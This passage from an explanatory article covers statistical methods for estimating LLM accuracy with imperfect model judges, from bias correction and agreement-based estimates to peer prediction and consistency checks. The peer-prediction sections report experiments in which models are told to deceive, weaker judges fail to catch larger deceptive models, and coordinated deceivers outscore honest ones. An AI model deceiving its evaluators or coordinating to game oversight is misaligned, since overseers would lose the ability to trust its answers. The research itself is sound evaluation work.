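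That is the worst case, and a low agreement rate can be harmless. In another MMLU experiment, a simulated judge gave the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, yet it preserved the ranking almost perfectly. Rankings become less accurate when a judge's mistakes favour some models over others, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

Arawjo found a similar problem in simulated experiments where the groups being compared did not differ. A standard statistical test should find a difference in only 5% of such cases. When the tests used uncorrected judge scores on a rating scale, false findings were most common when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because random noise in a judge's scores hides its bias, while even a small bias can look statistically significant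 when the scores are consistent. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with an agreement of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time. Prediction-powered versions of the tests lowered the rate to about 5%.

### At most twice the labels

Correction removes the bias, but how many labels does the judge save? If the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs, f̄_N has no sampling error, and the variance of the weighted estimate is Var(y − λf)/n. Choosing the best λ is then the same as fitting a straight line that predicts the lawyer's mark from the judge's verdict. That line explains a share ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between the two, and leaves

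Var(y)(1 − ρ²)/n

So n labels with the judge give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels without it. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores and randomly chosen labels, no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better.

Dorner and colleagues' main result concerns a judge that is no better at judging than the model is at the task. If the model's success rate is b, and the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but at a rate no higher than b, then ρ² is at most one half. They prove this by checking every case with calculus, but there is a shorter argument.

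1. Try to guess from the judge's verdict whether an output is right. We could follow the judge, do the opposite, always guess "right" or always guess "wrong". Always guessing "right" fails 1 − b of the time, and under the assumptions above none of the other three fails less often.
2. Now split the outputs into those the judge accepts and those it rejects, and let r be the share of right answers in one of these groups. The best guess for that group fails at a rate of r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller. The variance within the group is r(1 − r), which is at least half that failure rate. Averaged over both groups, the variance that the judge leaves unexplained is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
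3. The total variance is b(1 − b). The unexplained share, 1 − ρ², is therefore at least (1 − b)/2 divided by b(1 − b), or 1/(2b). Since b is at most 1, this share is at least one half.

The judge can therefore at best double the value of the labels, no matter how many outputs it grades.

Most judges fall well short of that. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. We would expect these results from 1,000 outputs.

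| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The judge's verdict is correct on 880 outputs, or 88%, which is just below the model's own success rate. The squared correlation is

ρ² = (810 × 70 − 90 × 30)² / (900 × 100 × 840 × 160) ≈ 0.24

so 200 labels are worth at most 200/0.76, or about 264. The confidence interval shrinks from 4.2 points either way to 3.6. The judge adds so little because more than half of the outputs it rejects are actually right. If the firm subtracted the full bias instead of using the best weight, its 200 labels would be worth only about 155, and it would have done better to ignore the judge.

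Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest savings on real benchmarks. On MMLU, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when the leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, using GPT-4 as a judge came close to doubling the value of the experts' labels for some models but never did. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly exceeded the factor of two when judging a model about 5% less accurate than itself, but not when judging the stronger Claude 3.5. All these models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are involved. It also applies to human crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade.

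Even a small saving can be worthwhile when labels are expensive. If the lawyer needs an hour for each mark, a judge that makes 200 marks as informative as 264 saves 64 hours. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. In simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 made the labels as informative as about 1.6 times as many. A judge that is no more accurate than the model can exceed the recommended ρ² only slightly, because its ρ² can't be higher than 0.5. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition, and treats 15 as the minimum.

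### Easier checks and better sampling

The factor-two limit doesn't apply if the judge is right more often than the model it judges. This is most likely when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a model may struggle to find every clause in a loan agreement that affects the repayment date, while a judge that receives the relevant clauses only has to check the date against them. The judge can also be more accurate when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or when a strong model judges a weaker one.

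If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the limit rises to 2/ε. For example, suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the judge correctly grades 98% of both right and wrong answers. The judge errs a fifth as often as the model, so the limit is a factor of 10. The actual gain is about 5.2, which makes 200 labels with the judge equivalent to about 1,050 without it. To keep that gain, the judge has to improve along with the models it grades. If the next model is right 99% of the time and the judge stays the same, the judge errs more often than the model, and the 200 labels are equivalent to only about 293.

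Another option is stratified sampling, in which the firm divides the outputs into groups, corrects the judge within each group and weights the results by group size. A judge that is weaker than the model overall may still be stronger on, say, employment contracts. The limit applies separately within each group, so the firm gains more where the judge is stronger. However, it needs enough labels in every group.

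Dorner and colleagues tested this on the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain did not exceed a factor of two in any subject. Even when the stronger models judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in only six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama 3.1 405B. These figures measure only what the judge adds, and stratified sampling can make estimates more precise without any judge.

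An evaluator can also use early results to decide what to label next. Ordinary prediction-powered inference doesn't allow this, because it assumes that earlier results don't affect which items are labeled. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings in which earlier votes determine which two models people compare next.

### Using known error rates

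The factor-two limit also assumes that the evaluator knows nothing about the judge except what the new labels reveal. Suppose the firm already knows that the judge accepts a share q₁ of right answers and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones. It can then work backwards from the judge's raw pass rate, p̂, to the model's true success rate:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen derived this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. The judge in the table has a raw pass rate of 84%, and the formula gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 90%, the model's true success rate.

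If the firm knows the error rates exactly, the benefit keeps growing as the judge grades more outputs. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance falls by a factor of 1 + (N/n)ρ². With 10,000 judged outputs (N), 200 labels (n) and a ρ² of 0.24, that factor is about 13, so the 200 labels give about the same precision as 2,600 labels would without the judge.

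Nobody knows the error rates exactly, but an evaluator may be able to put bounds on them. For instance, the firm might specify that the judge catches between 60% and 80% of bad summaries. Shen and colleagues' method searches for the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, considering only error rates within the bounds. Without bounds, the method was about as accurate as *PPI++*, but correct bounds made it substantially more accurate in simulations, especially when labels were few or the judge was poor.

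Shen and colleagues also tested whether bounds from one dataset work on another. A small language model classified online comments as toxic or not, and a larger one judged whether its answers were correct. On a related dataset of hate speech, the judge caught 94.8% of the classifier's mistakes and wrongly flagged 6.3% of its correct answers. The researchers centred their bounds on these figures and applied them to the toxicity dataset, where the true rates were 93.9% and 5.3%. With 50 labels and 10,000 judged comments, the method was more accurate than every practical alternative they tried.

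But if the true rates lie outside the bounds, the estimate will be biased, and grading more outputs won't remove the bias. In simulations, tight bounds in the wrong place could cancel the method's advantage over *PPI++*, while looser bounds were safer. A revised version avoids outside assumptions by calculating the bounds from the labels. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, or by about 30% when combined with stratification. The smaller gain is unsurprising, because bounds calculated from the same labels add no outside information.

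### Reusing labels from another model

The firm would need the fewest trusted labels if it could measure the judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for every later one. Reusing the judge's bias doesn't work, because the bias depends on how often the model is right. The judge in the table accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. It scores a model that is right 60% of the time at 66%, which is 6 points too high, and a model that is right 90% of the time at 84%, which is 6 points too low. If the firm subtracted the first model's bias from the second model's score, it would get 78% instead of 90%.

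Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't have this problem if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. The rates may differ, since a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. When the labels do come from the model being tested, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found *PPI++* more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula for yes-or-no scores.

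*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a judge's error rates across models can make a comparison much worse. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw scores from two different judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

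This happened because the judges were better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler measures this ability with J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The two judges had a J of 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers, but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so a low J magnifies any error in the assumed rates. *PPI++* with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, nearly three times its real lead.

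Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and not sharing error rates if the values clearly differ. This check can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Error rates did transfer successfully between comment datasets, but there the model and judge stayed the same and only the material changed. The law firm can therefore reuse error rates more safely for a new batch of similar contracts than for a new model, which needs its own random sample of the lawyer's marks.

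## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Suppose the law firm has 500 yes-or-no questions about contracts that no court has decided. Nobody knows the right answers yet, so the senior lawyer can't supply even a small set of trusted marks. But the firm can put every question to several models and count how often they agree. Under strong assumptions, it can calculate each model's accuracy from those counts.

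### How agreement can reveal accuracy

The method comes from medicine, where doctors can record different things about the same patient and nobody knows which record is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from the records alone. The method assumes that observers err independently given the truth. For AI models, this means that among questions whose right answer is yes, one model wrongly answering no does not change the chance that another does too.

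The simplest case has three models and yes-or-no questions, and each model is equally likely to err whether the right answer is yes or no. Let pᵢ be the accuracy of model i, and let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, so that a model that guesses has an a of 0 and a perfect one has an a of 1. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(i and j agree) = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ) = (1 + aᵢaⱼ)/2

If cᵢⱼ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, then cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. Three models give three of these equations, with three unknowns. To find a₁, we multiply the two equations that contain it and divide by the third:

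c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃)/(a₂a₃) = a₁²

Suppose models A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For model A, a² is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so a is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, or accuracies of 80% and 70%.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. The agreement rates would be the same in either case, because reversing every model's answers doesn't change how often the models agree. So the evaluator has to assume that most of the models beat chance.

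The estimates also require many questions. With 500, a true agreement rate of 62% could easily be measured as 60% by chance, which would raise the estimate of A's accuracy from 90% to 94%.

Dawid and Skene's full method allows more than two possible answers and lets each rater's error rates depend on which answer is right. It estimates these rates by expectation-maximisation (EM), which can start from a majority vote.

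1. Treat the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Calculate each rater's error rates against those answers, and how common each answer is.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each question.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step gives more accurate models more weight. If A says yes while B and C say no, and the two answers are equally common, the evidence for yes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 and the evidence for no is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The chance that no is correct is therefore only 51%, even though two of the three models chose it.

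*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to panels of model judges and uses their majority votes to decide which of the two mirror-image solutions is correct.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

If A and B make mistakes independently, they are both wrong on 10% × 20% = 2% of the questions. Suppose instead that they learned from the same outdated textbook and are both wrong on 7%. Their accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but they now agree 84% of the time. The formula then gives a = √(0.68 × 0.32/0.24) ≈ 0.95, so it estimates A's accuracy at about 98%. The estimate for B rises to 86%, while the estimate for C falls to 67% because C doesn't share their mistakes.

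With three models, the firm would have no warning of this, since three unknowns can fit almost any three agreement rates. A fourth model, D, provides a check. If all errors are independent, then

c_AB × c_CD = c_AC × c_BD = c_AD × c_BC

because each product equals a_A × a_B × a_C × a_D. If D is 75% accurate, the first product in our example is 0.136 and the other two are 0.096. The firm would know that something was wrong, but not whether A and B share errors or C and D do.

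The check fails when all the models share errors to the same degree, which can happen simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every model gets 99% of the easy ones and 61% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Even if the models' errors are independent within each half, every pair agrees about 75% of the time, instead of the 68% expected if errors were independent across the whole test. The formula then estimates every model's accuracy at about 85.5%, and adding more models of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

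Medical statisticians had the same problem with diagnostic tests that tend to fail on the same patients. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) studied how such dependence affects the estimates. For language models, the method's usefulness depends on how many errors they share.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

The largest study of shared errors between models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of over 350 models. When two models both got a question from the HELM leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which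 have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

Part of this agreement comes from the questions. If one wrong option attracts 80% of all wrong answers and two others attract 10% each, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this effect in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, and for each pair they used the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how often two wrong models would match by chance. The remaining excess agreement averaged about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible.

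That correction is useful for finding out whether models have similar flaws. But the three-model formula still fails when two models share an error, whether the cause is their training or a question that misleads everyone.

Models can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which model was right.

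Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. Their average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases. The models tended to overestimate the same things, so averaging their answers would leave much of the error in place. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading models of the time, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of people.

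### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Statisticians summarise such correlations as an effective number of raters. If n raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

n_eff equals the number of raters, n, when ρ is 0, but it cannot exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive, no matter how many raters are on the panel.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. A majority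 vote of nine independent models with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would be if the models erred independently. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent models would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli tried to improve the panel with the Dawid-Skene method and with votes weighted by accuracy. On every dataset, each method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voting, even when the calculation could use the correct labels. These results measure how well the methods combine votes rather than how well they estimate accuracy, but both uses assume that the models err independently.

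Some items may have had no clear answer, because Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed on. Still, the result was similar on a set of chatbot comparisons, where the panel's accuracy reached 93% and its nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

### Whether better models share more errors

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance:

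κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

For two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right, the expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1²/3 ≈ 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is about 0.36. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the rise.

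Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three recent frontier models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small models with publicly available weights. Together, the three frontier models were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For two judges that each err on 8% of items, this would mean both err on about 5% of items instead of about 0.6%.

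The three-model formula would overestimate accuracy on these results. If all three models are 92% accurate and every pair has an error correlation of 0.56, the formula would estimate their accuracy at about 97% and miss more than half of their errors. On a set of safety comparisons, the same models had an error correlation of 0.60, and the formula would estimate their accuracy at about 91%, although they matched the reference labels only 71% of the time.

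Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend, since they matter most when scores are high and would make even two perfect models appear to share every error. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among the small models, but this is weak evidence about models that are right more than 90% of the time. The trend also isn't uniform, since three Gemini models had a correlation of 0.32 on the safety comparisons, little more than the small models' 0.29. But three studies with different models and measures found the same pattern, so the firm would be unwise to assume that the best models err independently.

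Similarity between models' errors can also bias model judges. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge from another company may therefore still be biased if its mistakes resemble those of the model it is grading.

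### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement is more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. Two models that make unrelated mistakes in a long calculation will rarely reach the same wrong number, while two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had a single model write 12 solutions to each problem, then chose among them by how well they agreed with other models' answers. On every benchmark with room for improvement, this method picked correct solutions more often than the alternatives tested, including a model trained to check each step. The gain came from using models whose errors were less correlated.

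An evaluator can look for models whose errors are less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and small models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own, so a more independent panel isn't always more accurate.

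Measuring error correlations requires labels. Tieman and Markou tried to predict them without labels. They had the models answer 100 open-ended prompts and ran a compression program on the text. If two models' answers follow similar patterns, the program can compress them together into less space. After a correction for character frequency, the pairs whose answers had the least in common had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most in common. Similarity of meaning alone didn't predict this agreement. The relationship with compression is fairly weak, so the firm could use it to choose a varied panel but not to calculate how many errors the panel shares.

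### Disagreement between training runs

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found a way to estimate an image classifier's accuracy without labels. They trained the same classifier twice on the same data, changing only random details such as the order of the images. The share of new images on which the two versions disagreed was close to the error rate of each.

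This is surprising, because two classifiers that each err on 10% of the images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the training runs are well calibrated as a group. Suppose that 90% of runs call a certain kind of image a cat and 10% call it a dog. Calibration means that 90% of those images are cats and 10% are dogs. Two random runs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A random run is also wrong with probability 18%, because the true labels are split between cat and dog in the same proportions as the runs' predictions.

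The equality held approximately on several standard image sets. When the new images were in a different style, such as paintings instead of photographs, it held in some cases and failed in others. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) showed that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an evaluator most needs the estimate. Checking the calibration on new data requires labels. The law firm has a more basic problem, since it can't train a leading language model twice.

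### Proving that a judge is poor

All these estimates depend on assumptions about how errors arise. Without those assumptions, we can still draw weaker conclusions from logic alone. If two judges disagree on whether 30 of 100 summaries are accurate, at least one is wrong each time, so at least one judge must have made 15 or more mistakes.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm. The evaluator sets a minimum standard, and a program checks every possible answer key for one under which all the judges would meet it. If there is none, at least one judge is below the standard.

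Suppose the firm requires each judge to pass at least 60% of the good summaries and reject at least 60% of the bad ones. Of 100 summaries, judge A passes 90 and judge B passes 40. Judge A rejected only 10, so it can meet the standard only if at most 16 summaries are bad. Judge B passed only 40, so it can meet the standard only if at most 66 are good. If both judges met the standard, there could be at most 82 summaries in total, but there are 100, so at least one judge falls short.

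The argument holds however strongly the judges' errors are correlated, and it produces no false alarms as long as every item has a right answer. But it can't show which judge is wrong, and it can't detect judges who agree on a wrong answer. It also gives only a limit on the judges' accuracy, and their true accuracy may be far from that limit.

Such a limit is easy to overstate, as Corrada-Emmanuel's own example shows. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. One chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other's counts were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that no answer key would let both graders be right more than 46% of the time on each of the three verdicts. However, a key with 5 first answers, 15 second answers and 5 ties would let both be right at least 60% of the time on each, so these counts would not justify an alarm set at 50%. The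 principle is still sound, and the human verdicts Corrada-Emmanuel used as the answer key show that both graders were poor on at least one verdict.

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) also suggests using the alarm when an evaluator suspects that the answer key is wrong. The firm could enter the key as another rater, and an alarm would then mean that either a judge or the key is below the standard.

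### Peer prediction

Agreement methods take the models' answers as given, but a model might answer dishonestly if it gains by doing so. Peer prediction scores answers in a way meant to make honesty the best strategy. Researchers developed it to collect honest answers from people when nobody could check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

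Each round involves three models. The source is the model whose answer is being scored, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a third model that tries to predict the target's answer. The expert first estimates how probable the target's answer is without help, then again after reading the source's answer. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

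If the source's answer doubles the probability that the expert assigns to the target's answer, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it halves that probability, the source scores −log 2. The models take turns as source and target, and each model's final score is its average as a source.

An example shows why this scoring rewards honesty. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely, that two models' honest answers match 80% of the time, and that the expert's predictions reflect this. An honest answer from the source then raises the expert's estimate for the matching answer from 50% to 80%. The source gains log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 in the 80% of cases where the answers match and loses 0.92 in the rest, for an average of about 0.19. A source that always gives the same vague reply doesn't change the expert's prediction and scores 0. A source that reverses its honest answer usually makes the expert's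 prediction worse and loses about 0.64 on average.

A well-informed model can also score higher than a poorly informed one. Someone who knows the answer to a trick question can often guess which mistake others will make, but someone who made that mistake can't explain how others got the answer right.

The guarantee assumes that all the models, including the expert, start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its score by changing its strategy alone, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided that the differences are bounded and the pool of participants and experts is large and representative. The theorems apply to models that try to maximise the score, or that developers train to do so. Experiments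 are needed to determine whether the score works on ordinary models.

### How peer prediction compares with model judges

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including law, and hid the correct answers from the scoring method. They tested models from 135 million to 405 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores of three Llama models tended to rise with model size.

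They then told some copies of the same model to answer honestly and others to deceive, and checked whether the scores could separate the two groups. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert.

Qiu and colleagues explain that a weaker expert works better because it has to rely on the source's answer to predict the target's. An honest answer therefore helps it a lot, and a deceptive one hurts it a lot. A strong expert can mostly predict the target's answer by itself, so what the source wrote makes little difference.

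Peer prediction scores also worked as a training signal. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, then trained it to prefer answers with high scores. The second step recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. A judge with 7 billion parameters was less effective.

A separate test shows when a judge is the better choice. Qiu and colleagues measured how well each method's scores predicted whether an answer was correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the correlations, which tend to be low because answers are scored only as correct or incorrect.

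| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, peer prediction tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. The best judge also did better than the best peer prediction expert. So if the firm has a judge about as capable as the models it is assessing, it should use the judge. Peer prediction is most promising when the models are far stronger than any judge the firm can trust.

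The correlation between average score and accuracy across groups of questions also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' starting beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics. The method may therefore work poorly on undecided points of law. It also produces only a ranking, not an error rate.

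### Shared beliefs and coordinated answers

In peer prediction, an honest answer is one that reports what the model believes. If most models have learned the same wrong rule about notice periods, a model that repeats the rule helps the expert predict the other models' answers and earns a high score. A model that has learned the correct rule may lose points for stating it. Experts from the same developers could make this worse by predicting the same mistake.

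Coordination is a further risk. In the yes-or-no example, two models that both reverse their answers still match 80% of the time. If the expert expects matching answers, each model receives 0.19, the same as it would for answering honestly. The theorem establishes only that no other equilibrium yields more than honesty, and it doesn't cover groups of models that change their strategy together.

Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored better when half the group was deceptive, and results were mixed with three deceivers. Deceivers can outscore honest models without communicating. The deceivers here were copies of one model with similar instructions, and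 companies that run many copies of the same model create similar conditions.

Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. The firm could use points of law that courts have settled, and include models from several developers. This test would expose an expert that rewards common mistakes on settled law, but it can't reveal a mistake that the models share only on the undecided questions.

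## Testing a model for contradictions

The law firm can also compare a model's answers with one another. Suppose it asks the model each of its 500 undecided questions in two opposite forms, such as "Can the tenant end this lease early?" and "Is the tenant bound until this lease expires?" If the model answers yes to both, one answer is wrong, although nobody knows which. If the model contradicts itself on 40 of the questions, at least 40 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, so its error rate is at least 4%. Like the alarm for disagreeing judges, this test requires no assumption about how errors arise, only a rule that the right answers must satisfy.

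### From software testing to language models

Software testers often can't tell whether a program's output is right, which they call the oracle problem. In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way around it. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two cities. Checking the route by hand could take days, but adding a road to the map should never make the shortest route longer. A tester can run the program with and without an extra road, and if the route is longer with the road added, the program has a bug.

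*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that this method takes little work because a tester can write a rule once and apply it to millions of automatically generated cases. Meta, NASA and Google have used it. It also suits language models. For example, replacing a word in a review with a synonym shouldn't change whether a model classifies the review as positive. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied 36 such rules to three models in about 560,000 tests.

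### How to run a consistency check

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write a rule as a pair of conditions, P and Q. If the inputs satisfy P, the right answers must satisfy Q, so a model f is consistent if

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For forecasts, probability theory supplies the rules. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten, including these five.

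| Rule | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

The evaluator then takes four steps.

1. Generate linked questions. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write them, then used another model call to reject any that didn't fit the rule. This matters because "before June" and "by the end of June" look like paraphrases but aren't.
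2. Ask each question in a separate session. When Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked their main test model about 14 related events in one request, its contradictions almost disappeared. Users who ask one question at a time don't get that benefit.
3. Measure how far the answers are from satisfying the rule.
4. Repeat the questions to see how much of the violation is random. Fluri and colleagues asked the same forecasting question four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the large violations of the paraphrase rule.

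### A forecast that adds up to 115%

Suppose a client's case is going to trial. The model gives a 60% chance that the client will win and, in a separate session, a 55% chance that the client won't. The two should sum to 100%, but they sum to 115%. The second forecast implies a 45% chance of winning, which is 15 points below the first. Whatever the true chance is, the two forecasts' errors sum to at least 15 points, so at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more.

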